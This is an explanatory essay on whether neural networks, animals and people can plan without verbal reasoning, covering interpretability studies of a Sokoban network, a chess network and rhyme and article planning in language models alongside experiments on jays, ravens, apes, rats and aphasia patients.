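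Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a DRC network on harder levels. Their probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. The player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. The decoded plan improved about 60 per cent faster during these circles than at comparable moments. When the experimenters gave the network six free steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. Circling probably gives the network time to finish its plan before a push it cannot undo, and training probably reinforced the behaviour for that reason. If so, circling is a trained habit that makes planning work better.

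Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching, which they defined as generating several plans, predicting how each would turn out, and choosing the best. They found strong evidence that the network has plans, but tentatively concluded that it does not search, partly because they could not find where it stored a value for each plan.

In a follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism that looks more like search. They traced the plan to groups of activations they call path channels. Each channel covers the whole board and mostly stands for one direction of movement, so a high value at a square means that a box there will go that way. Learned weights extend a route square by square. They form part of a model of the game because they encode how a move in each direction changes position. Obstacles produce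 negative values, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps so that another route can take its place. When two routes for the same box conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

Deleting the information that 59 path channels carried from one step to the next reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the network's 37 other channels. The researchers also strengthened the weights that extend routes, which enabled a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level.

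The designers helped the network by arranging its activations in a grid that matches the board, but nobody wrote the procedure that extends, erases and selects routes. Bush and colleagues say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with tree search, but the network can also propose a move by itself after a single forward pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the network alone looks ahead. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker network does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook move while choosing the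 knight move.

Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations for one square with activations from a slightly different position. When they did this in a middle layer for the square of the later move (h4 in the example), the average effect was enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. For squares with no special role in the puzzle, even the largest effect was, on average, only enough to lower it to about 37 per cent. They also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. A probe identified the later move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

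These tests covered only one line of play in each puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network also represents alternative lines. Disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often led the network to choose the other. The paper also reports signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, but they were faint at that distance and varied greatly with the type of position.

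Look-ahead does not always determine the network's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network's intermediate layers arrive at the correct move but the final output is different. Almost half of these puzzles end in checkmate. The look-ahead mechanism was working normally, but the last layers favoured safe, quiet moves over sacrifices, a preference that presumably works well in most games. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations to counter that preference, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. A planned move and a habitual one can therefore compete within a single forward pass, and in these puzzles the network outputs the habitual one.

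### Skill without planning

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, some AI researchers argued that intelligent behaviour requires much less planning than their colleagues assumed. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises Rodney Brooks's view in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps sensing and acting does not need to represent it internally. Philip Agre and David Chapman made a related argument with Pengi, a program that played an arcade game by responding to the current situation without constructing plans.

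Chess seems a harder case for this view, because a good move often makes sense only in light of what follows. But in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network that plays very well without a search program. They took 10 million games between people and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine that does search, score every legal move in every position. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict those scores. The network plays the legal move with the highest predicted score. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It could not have done this by memorizing positions, since almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

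Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, whose ratings are on a different scale from the Lichess ones:

| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move-choosing network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move-choosing network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
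| Leela | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search still helps a great deal. It raises Leela's rating by 566 points, and on the usual scale Leela with search would score about 96 per cent against Leela without it. But the programs without search are also good, and some of them would beat a strong human player.

Ruoss and colleagues call their method amortised planning, because Stockfish did the searching in advance and training condensed the results into a network. One could see the network's play as a habit copied from a planner, but the lack of an external search program does not rule out something similar inside the network. Jenner and colleagues note that this network resembles Leela's in design and strength and may have learned to look ahead internally, though its rating alone cannot show whether it did.

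### Is planning a process or a kind of behaviour?

Whether a network like this plans also depends on how planning is defined. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possibilities, such as actions or plans, for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that does this a mesa-optimiser, and worry that its objective may differ from the one its designers intended. If planning requires this kind of search, a network that has only learned to imitate a planner does not plan, even if it plays well.

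Guez and colleagues prefer a behavioural definition of planning. They imagine a network that has learned to emulate a planning procedure almost perfectly, and ask whether a definition should exclude it. The network would show the same foresight as the procedure, and foresight is why people care about planning. Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning also allows for such near-equivalents.

Under the behavioural definition, it is hard to distinguish planning from an imitation that works only in familiar conditions, such as the rule "after winning by an unusual route, switch". Defenders of the definition can reply that planning requires foresight across many situations, and that the rule would soon fail. But nobody can test every situation, and knowing a system's internal process helps to predict how it will behave in the untested ones.

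The internal definition is hard to apply to borderline mechanisms. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) call the Sokoban network a mesa-optimiser because it builds competing routes and selects among them. But the network does not give each route a score that matches its expected reward. Training penalised every step, yet the activations along a route do not weaken as the route gets longer. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. Someone who requires an explicit score for each plan could therefore deny that the network searches.

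Bush and colleagues take a middle position, in which a planner must predict the consequences of possible actions and be guided by those predictions, but can do so by any method. The Sokoban network seems to meet this standard, and Leela's network probably does too in the puzzles where it finds the right move. Nobody has yet published the internal evidence that would settle whether Ruoss and colleagues' network does. The three definitions differ on which systems count as planners, but none requires verbal reasoning, self-representation or the evaluation of motives.

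### World models in general agents

The dispute would matter less if sufficiently skilful behaviour guaranteed a model inside the agent. Richens and colleagues prove a result close to this for an agent that can pursue many different goals, each with up to n subgoals, such as reaching a workshop and then alerting an engineer. The agent can make mistakes, but its chance of achieving each goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The environment must be finite and fully visible, its transition probabilities must stay fixed, and every state must be reachable from every other.

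Given such an agent, one can reconstruct a model of its environment just by examining which actions it chooses for which goals. If P is the true probability of a transition, the reconstructed value is off by at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If a transition has a probability of 0.7, as in the two-step task, and the agent's failure rate is 0.1, the largest possible error falls from about 0.34 when n is 5 to about 0.10 when n is 50. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model.

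The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observing which it pursues. One could find out what a gambler believes about a biased coin in the same way, by offering a bet on "at most 30 heads in 50 tosses" or "more than 30" and varying the number until the gambler changes sides. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a simulated environment with 20 states. The average error fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though the agent failed completely at some of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe.

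This result is stronger than the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that any effective controller must contain a model. Richens and colleagues point out that the older theorem shows only that, under certain assumptions, the controller responds to each situation in a fixed way, which would be true even of a controller that always did the same thing.

The new theorem counts against Brooks's view for agents that can pursue a wide range of long-term goals. His view could still hold in simpler cases, because Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate results of its actions does not need a model.

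But an agent can have a world model without using it to plan. For example, an agent could look up its actions in a table that lists the right one for every goal and every history of events. An observer could extract a world model from the table, but the agent would not be working out any consequences. Such a table would be far too large for any realistic environment, which makes it more likely that a capable general agent computes at least some of its choices from a compact model. This argument is practical and does not follow from the theorem. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their proof concerns the existence of a world model and not its use in planning.

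## Do animals and people plan without words?

People can plan without words, and some animals probably can too. Jays and rats have no language, so any planning they do is wordless, but what looks like planning may be trained habit. People certainly plan, but it is hard to rule out that they talk to themselves while doing it. Most of this evidence concerns verbal reasoning and shows much less about whether a planner must represent itself or examine its own thinking.

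### Hiding food for the morning

Scrub-jays hide food and return for it later. Raby and colleagues (2007) tested whether the birds do this with the next day in mind, in an experiment described in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021). On each of six days, a jay had access to one of two compartments, only one of which offered food during the first two hours of the day. On the sixth evening, the birds could hide food in both compartments for the first and only time. *Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026) reports that the eight jays hid an average of 16.3 items in the compartment without morning food and 5.4 in the other.

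The jays might have associated the first compartment with hunger. In a second experiment, they got breakfast in both compartments but a different food in each, and they preferred to store in each compartment the food it had lacked. They could not have learned this from the results of earlier hiding, because they had not hidden food there before.

Another explanation is that jays tend to spread each type of food evenly, so that a thief who raids one place does not take all of one type. This requires remembering which foods were found where, but not thinking about tomorrow. Amodio and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other in Eurasian jays. The birds visited three compartments in rotation over nine days, while the food alternated daily between peanuts and macadamia nuts. A compartment might therefore offer peanuts, then macadamias, then peanuts, with macadamias due next.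 A bird that anticipated the next visit would hide peanuts there, whereas a bird making up for past shortages would hide macadamias. The jays instead spread their food evenly across the compartments.

This result does not refute the scrub-jay experiment, because the species was different and the birds had to extrapolate two overlapping cycles. But *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* notes that the scrub-jay result also failed to replicate in Canada jays. The evidence from food hiding is therefore suggestive at best.

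### Saving tools

Food hiding may also depend on a specialised instinct, so other researchers have tested animals on tasks they do not face in the wild. In *Apes save tools for future use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get a treat out of an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose from suitable and unsuitable tools, and sent the ape to a waiting room for an hour. To succeed, the ape had to take a suitable tool and bring it back. Science News' *Mental Leap* reported that six apes succeeded in an average of 7 out of 16 trials, although one succeeded in 15. Some apes also succeeded after a 14-hour delay.

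*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) reports similar tests on five ravens. The birds learned to open a box with a stone and to exchange a bottle cap for food. Later, in a different place, they chose from a tray holding the useful object and three useless ones, then waited 15 minutes for the box or the trading partner to appear. On average, they chose the stone and used it successfully in about 11 of 14 trials. They chose the bottle cap 143 times out of 144 and exchanged about three quarters of the caps they took. After a 17-hour delay, they succeeded in about nine out of ten trials.

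The ravens also chose the useful object over an immediate treat in about 73 per cent of trials, even though they had to wait 15 minutes for the better reward. When that reward was close by and available straight away, they chose the object every time.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both the ape and the raven experiments with a learner that never looks ahead. It is a version of the model-free method, and it stores two kinds of value. One, v, is the value of an action in a given situation, like Q in the two-step task. The other, w, is the value of being in the situation. When an action leads from situation S to situation S′, the learner updates both:

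change in v(S, action) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S, action)]

change in w(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here u is the inborn value of something such as food, and Lind set the learning rate α at 0.2. Suppose a good reward is worth 6, and the box and the stone start with a w of zero. The first time the simulated raven uses the stone and gets food, the value of the box rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The next time it picks up the stone and comes to the box, the value of the stone rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. After enough repetitions, the stone is worth almost as much as the food. The simulated raven then prefers it to a small treat worth 2, without predicting what it will do with the stone.

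The simulated animals chose the useful objects well above chance. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as in the real experiments, because the ravens had more training and had already learned that the other objects were useless. When Lind removed w from the model, the simulated ravens took the small treat instead.

Kabadayi and Osvath had given two reasons to think the ravens were not acting from habit. The birds chose the right object in all eight of their first trials, before they could have learned from the test. They also chose it more often when the reward was near, which suggests they were not just attracted to an object they had come to value. Lind's model can explain both results. The ravens had made 35 rewarded exchanges in training before their first test with the bottle cap, and when the reward was near, every correct choice could be rewarded immediately.

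The model fits one of the ape results less well. In a control experiment, four new apes received a reward for bringing the tool back, but did not have to use it. If the apes had merely learned that the tool was valuable, they should have kept bringing it. Two never brought it back and the other two seldom did, so the apes returned it less often than the model predicted. Lind suggests that the long gap between picking up the tool and getting the reward made the connection hard to learn.

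Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In a reply to critics that Lind quotes, Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as making decisions about futures the animal cannot currently sense, in areas where it has no inborn predisposition. Lind's learner meets this definition, although Lind says it cannot simulate different outcomes. If planning means working out where actions would lead, the learner does not plan. The simulations show only that researchers cannot tell from these experiments whether ravens and apes plan in this sense.

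*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes a harder test, designed by a team that included both believers and sceptics. The researchers taught crows to use a stick with one apparatus, a stone with a second and a hook with a third. In each trial, a crow saw one apparatus with food in it and then moved to another compartment. Five minutes later it chose among the three tools, a ball and a piece of apple, and ten minutes after that it could return to the apparatus. The crows learned this sequence with only the stick apparatus, and the researchers then tested them with the other two. A crow that chose whichever object had brought the most food in this procedure would pick the stick and fail.

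One of the four crows chose correctly in nine of ten trials, two did so in seven, and one in three. Guessing would give about two correct choices. This is better evidence of planning than the raven experiment because a tool's general value cannot explain the crows' choices. A crow could still have chosen correctly by remembering the last apparatus it saw and taking the tool it associated with that apparatus, without expecting to see it again. Boeckle and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule out associative learning. They suggest removing or destroying the apparatus in front of the bird before it chooses. A crow that was planning should then take the apple.

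### Routes in the rat brain

Brain recordings can provide evidence that behaviour alone cannot. A rat's hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each most active when the rat is in a particular location. When several place cells fire in order, researchers can read the sequence as a path. *Is there a pilot in the brain?* explains that while a rat is fairly still, its place cells can replay a past journey in about 50 to 100 milliseconds.

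Johnson and Redish found place-cell sequences that ran ahead of the rat at points where it had to choose a path. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) found that just before a rat set off for a remembered goal, its place cells often traced a path from where it was toward that goal. Pendleton and Clayton describe this as a possible mechanism for evaluating alternative routes. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* presents a computer model that produced new routes across familiar ground without storing any individual route, so the sequences need not be recordings of earlier journeys.

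Like the probes of the Sokoban network, these recordings do not by themselves show that the rat uses the path to choose where to go. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals could take new routes to a familiar goal when the hippocampus was not working. Other brain regions may have planned those routes, or the animals may have used a simpler method, such as heading for a landmark. The recordings therefore make wordless planning in rats plausible, but the hippocampus is not needed for every new route.

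Similar activity occurs in people. *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation* reports that while people planned a route, activity in the hippocampus carried information about the particular sequence that led to their goal.

### Planning after losing language

Aphasia is a loss of language, usually caused by brain damage. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews studies of people with severe aphasia, who have great difficulty with both vocabulary and grammar. Some of them can still plan, solve mathematical problems, find their way around and reason about causes. The researchers who studied them checked that they had lost language itself, not just the ability to hear or pronounce words. This is the most direct evidence that people can plan without verbal reasoning.

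These patients had language before their injuries, and words may have helped them learn to plan. Deaf children who grow up with little or no access to language offer a partial test of this. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these children can still learn mathematics and work out chains of causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. So learning complex reasoning does not seem to require language, though lacking it does harm.

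Brain scans of healthy people also suggest that planning does not require language. The areas that respond to language are largely quiet during mathematics, logic, and tests of working memory and self-control. Fedorenko and colleagues do not list a planning puzzle among these tasks, so the scans support the case only indirectly. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull disagrees with their wider conclusion and argues that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself. Watumull bases this argument on aesthetics and linguistic theory, and would need to explain how patients can plan after losing most of their language.

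### Blocking inner speech

Psychologists often test planning with a puzzle called the Tower of London. It has three coloured balls and three pegs: a tall one that holds three balls, a middle one that holds two and a short one that holds one. The player moves one ball at a time, always from the top of a peg, and tries to reach a target arrangement in as few moves as possible. Suppose red sits on blue on the tall peg and green is on the middle peg. The target has blue on the short peg and red on green. Moving red onto green and then blue to the short peg solves the puzzle in two moves. Someone who starts by moving red to the short peg blocks the peg that blue needs.

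Experimenters test whether people use inner speech for such tasks by asking them to repeat a word aloud as they work. Williams, Bowler and Jarrold (2012) found that this substantially harmed performance on the Tower of London in non-autistic adults, but not in autistic adults. Repeating a word impaired short-term memory in both groups, so the autistic adults did use inner speech for remembering, but apparently not for planning.

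Blocking speech can therefore make planning worse, at least in people who normally talk themselves through a problem. One likely reason is that someone solving a puzzle has to remember the moves they have already worked out, and *Inner Speech*, a review of the research, explains that silently repeating information keeps it in memory. Words also help people keep track of rules. *The influence of articulatory suppression on the control of implicit sequence knowledge* describes an experiment in which people sorted cards by a rule that changed without warning. Having to keep speaking made people more likely to continue with the old rule after the first change, but having to listen for tones did not.

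If people score lower while repeating words or sounds, this shows only that inner speech was helping, and the method is imprecise. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* finds that experimenters differ widely in what they ask people to repeat and at what rhythm, which may affect how much inner speech the repetition blocks.

Some adults report having little or no inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) found that these adults were worse at remembering words and judging rhymes, but no worse at switching between tasks. This suggests that people can manage some demanding tasks without much inner speech, perhaps by using other strategies. The study did not include a planning puzzle, so it does not show how well these adults plan.

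### Is reflection a later addition?

Two well-known accounts of how minds evolved treat planning as older than language or reflection. In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Daniel Dennett describes four types of creature. Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and natural selection eliminates the ones whose behaviour fails. Skinnerian creatures try things and repeat whatever brings a reward, as Lind's simulated ravens do. Popperian creatures test possible actions in their heads first, so a bad idea can fail without killing them. Gregorian creatures also think with tools from their culture, above all words. A Popperian creature can therefore plan without verbal reasoning. Dennett's scheme classifies minds, and experiments have to establish which animals belong to each type.

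In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies apes and children, argues that early mammals evolved an executive tier, which lets a squirrel, for example, imagine the results of different actions before it acts. He thinks great apes later evolved a reflective tier that monitors and controls the executive one. If he is right, squirrels can plan without metareasoning, and apes use it to improve a kind of planning that other mammals already have.

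The experiments on tools and food do not test this claim, because they record what an animal chose and not whether it monitored its own thinking. They also do not show whether the animal represents itself. Pendleton and Clayton write that human foresight involves awareness of oneself as the same person through time. A jay that stores food for the morning might imagine itself waking up hungry, or it might represent only that one compartment will be empty, and it could hide the same 16 items in either case. Studies of patients with aphasia do not settle these questions either, because the patients have lost much of their language, but nothing suggests that they have lost the ability to represent themselves or to notice a mistake in their reasoning.

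## Do language models plan without writing the plan down?

Language models can plan a word or a short phrase ahead without writing the plan down. The best evidence comes from experiments in which altering a model's activations changed both a later word and the words leading up to it. There is much less evidence of longer hidden plans, and researchers disagree about how common even the short ones are. These experiments concern only one of the four senses of reflection, verbal reasoning.

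### Why predicting a later word is not enough

A simple way to look for a hidden plan is to train a probe that predicts, from a model's current activations, a word the model will write later. A probe can succeed by picking up information the model never uses, though several studies have treated success as evidence of planning.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui trained probes on 1,000 rhyming couplets to predict the rhyme at the end of the second line from the activations at the line break before it. The rhyme came eight tokens later on average, and the probes did far better than similar probes predicting eight tokens ahead in ordinary text. But the line break comes just after the word that sets the rhyme. If the first line ends in "fright", information about "fright" may carry over into the activations at the line break. A probe could use that information to predict "night"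 even if the model never used it that way.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore require evidence of cause and effect. They call it forward planning when a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, and backward planning when the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. Their definition of latent planning requires both. The model still writes from left to right, and "backward" means only that the planned word influences the words before it.

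### How a model arrives at "an accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3, a family of openly available models, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant". Because "a" is much more common than "an", a model that chose the article without regard to the noun would usually write "a".

To trace what happens inside the models, they used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express part of each layer's work as a set of features. Most features are inactive at any moment, and each ideally stands for one concept, so they are easier to interpret than raw activations. In the version of Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the process goes roughly like this:

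1. By the time the model reaches "is", the words about financial records have activated features for "accountant".
2. These activate features that promote writing the word "accountant".
3. Those in turn activate features that promote the matching article.
4. The model writes "an", and writes "accountant" on a later forward pass.

Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the "accountant" features cause the choice of article. When a model had chosen the right article, they set the features for the planned noun to zero, and performance fell on prompts that required "an". When a model had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied those features by five, and performance on the "an" prompts improved drastically. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Neither change made much difference when the right answer was "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default, without needing a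 plan.

Another possible explanation is that the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly, without any intermediate step. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment while holding all the other features fixed, which blocks indirect influence. The effects became much weaker, so the features that promote the article seem to be an important intermediate step.

Of the five models traced, only the largest chose "an" reliably, in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a", and the models with 4 and 8 billion fell in between. The weaker models could work out an answer and still choose the wrong word before it. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", they could produce "there are 1 dog". The two mid-sized models had the right kind of features for choosing "an", but far fewer of these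 features were active when the models got it wrong.

### The rabbit couplet

This way of testing for planning comes from a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, which Maar and colleagues describe. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

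When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. They could also get the model to end the line with "green", which neither rhymes nor fits the context, by injecting a representation of that word.

With "rabbit" suppressed, the model also changed the rest of the line, writing "His hunger was a powerful habit" and dropping the comparison that had led up to an animal. The planned word therefore influenced the line's structure as well as its ending, which meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. However, Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence is a small number of persuasive examples from one proprietary model, so outsiders cannot reproduce it.

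### Rhymes in other models

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen-3, using 985 opening lines. The largest model they traced produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. To test forward planning, they steered the models by weakening the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthening features for a different one. In the larger models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. This is not far below the normal rate, so the features help to cause the later rhyme.

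To test for backward planning, the researchers compared second lines written with and without steering toward a new rhyme. They removed the last word of each line and had the model supply another while they steered it toward that rhyme. Steering had changed the middle of the lines, but the model completed both sets with the new rhyme equally well. If it had prepared for that rhyme, it should have done better on the steered lines.

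The model's circuits suggest that it begins the second line with little planning and finds the rhyme later. As the line nears its end, features that detect this seem to make the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme.

The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" became active before the model wrote that word. When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features while models continued simple stories, the larger models sometimes produced a whole phrase that suited the word, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream".

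Maar and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion after testing 23 models from four families, including Qwen-3, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Their steering method is simpler. To push a model from rhymes with "sick" toward rhymes with "pain", for example, they calculated:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for lines rhyming with "pain" − average activation for lines rhyming with "sick")

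They added this vector to the model's activations at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. In all but the models that were worst at rhyming, the target rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

The test of backward planning removes a couplet's first line and the last word of its second, then has the model fill in the missing word. For example, one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". Without the first line, the model should seldom choose a word ending in "-ick" unless the rest of the second line leads toward one. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. For lines written under steering, the models chose the new rhyme at similar rates.

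Maar and colleagues also tested answers to questions. When they steered a model at the question mark from a noun like "eye" toward one like "heart", it used "an" less and "a" more, before it had written the noun. This happened in all 23 models.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it pointed to a specific later word and if suppressing it early changed the next token, changed at least one token in between, and removed the later word. No feature in the model met these criteria. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, when cues about sound and about compulsion ("had to grab") seem to have combined to select the word. The paper calls this improvisation.

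The same model did appear to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which Python numbers 1 because it counts from 0. A feature for "1" was already active when the model was about to write the comma after the list's name. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of adding the sorting rule, and the program failed its test. The comma is useful only if a rule follows, so the model seems to have chosen an early step to prepare for a later one. But the earliest such feature was in the network's first layer, which has combined little information from the rest of the text, so suppressing it may have disrupted the code for some other reason.

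### Where the rhyme is held

Ma and Rui investigated which part of the text a model relies on when it rhymes. For example, they ran models on a line ending in "fright" but replaced some activations with those from the same line ending in "fear". In one successful case, the model then completed the couplet with "and hoped that someone would appear". They tested 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters on five pairs of lines.

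Replacing the activations at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in most models, and did so in 76 per cent of attempts with the largest Qwen-3 model. Replacing them at the line break worked in 67 per cent of attempts with Gemma-3-27B, but in no more than 7 per cent with any other model. Yet probes had found information about the rhyme there in the largest model of each family, so most of these models seem not to use it. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) accounted for about 90 per cent of the effect.

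These results matter for interpreting steering. Changing the activations at "fright" may be much like giving the model a first line that ends in "fear". The model could then rhyme with "fear" by looking back at it when needed, without having set a goal in advance. An effect at the line break is better evidence that the model prepared something before starting the new line. By this standard, the evidence of advance planning is stronger for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B than for most of the other models.

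### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about couplets comes from the tests of backward planning:

| Study | What counts as backward planning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | A line written under steering is easier to complete with the new rhyme than the original line | Little sign of it in Qwen-3 models |
| Maar and colleagues | The second line alone leads back to the intended rhyme more often than chance | Present in all 23 models |
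| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing features for a specific later word changes the words before it and removes the word itself | Absent in Gemma-2-2B on the carrot couplet |

The first two studies both include Qwen-3 models, so the choice of models cannot fully explain why their results differ. Hanna and Ameisen continued to steer toward the new rhyme while the model completed the line. This steering may have supplied most of what the model needed, making a modest contribution from the line itself hard to detect. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so they could detect even a slight preference for a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that their method misses some rhyme features, which may have weakened their steering.

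Nainani and colleagues' test is also more demanding because it checks for a specific word. A model that prepared for any word rhyming with "grab it", without choosing one, could pass Maar and colleagues' test but fail this one.

The findings about "a" and "an" conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues measured whether steering moved a model's choice of article in the right direction, while Hanna and Ameisen measured whether a model chose the right article without steering. A small model could respond to steering and still usually choose wrongly without it, which fits the partly developed mechanisms that Hanna and Ameisen found in the mid-sized models.

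But the models differ. Ma and Rui applied the same test to all 14, and only Gemma-3-27B depended on the line break. Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large, did not, so size cannot be the only factor. Training probably matters too. Maar and colleagues found that models further trained to follow instructions had better planning scores. Nainani and colleagues found that the version of Gemma-2-2B without this training did worse on the programming tasks that involved planning, though it still solved those that needed only improvisation.

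Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models might be slow to learn to plan because ordinary training never makes them continue from their own mistakes. In ordinary training, a model predicts each token of an existing text. If it fails to predict "an", the text still supplies "an" before the model has to predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning on text the model has written itself may put more pressure on it to plan.

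### Is preparing a word too slight to count?

Someone could accept all these results and still deny that they show planning. When a person says "an accountant", we would normally say they chose a word, not that they made a plan. Perhaps the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit that takes several tokens to write.

Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the verb also depends on a number the model has not yet written. The reply is convincing, because a model is unlikely to have learned every such combination as one long word, but it does not show that the model considered any alternatives.

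If planning means working out where different actions would lead, the "accountant" example is at best a borderline case. The model settles on a noun and chooses the article to match. The Sokoban network, by contrast, builds competing routes and abandons blocked ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer because it represented both "rabbit" and "habit", but the experiments do not show that it compared the lines each would produce. The "accountant" example better fits Bratman's sense of planning, in which commitment to an end constrains the steps toward it, though here the commitment lasts only a few tokens.

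Maar and colleagues reasonably defend the word "planning" by drawing a comparison with human speech and by pointing out that rhyming needs only a limited ability to plan. But with both arguments they concede that the plans are small. Hanna and Ameisen likewise say that even their 14-billion-parameter model rarely plans several tokens ahead.

Success on one task also doesn't mean that a model can plan in general. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma-2-9B that accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the effect of steering in four couplets. The heads that carry rhyme information contributed little when the model answered questions. Hanna and Ameisen also think models learn separate mechanisms for different tasks, starting with common tasks. These small plans refute the claim that a language model must write down every plan it follows, but they give little reason to think it could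 plan a week's travel without writing the plan down.

### Larger models

Later work at Anthropic found similar planning in a more capable model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description scores well if the reconstruction is close to the original.

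The description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the line break of the carrot couplet repeatedly mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and used the difference to steer the model. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, and one line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

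This is good evidence of forward planning, but the example is weaker evidence of backward planning because "His hunger was like a" suits a mouse as well as a rabbit. Steering also worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd text. The descriptions contained mistakes too, such as mentioning a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt.

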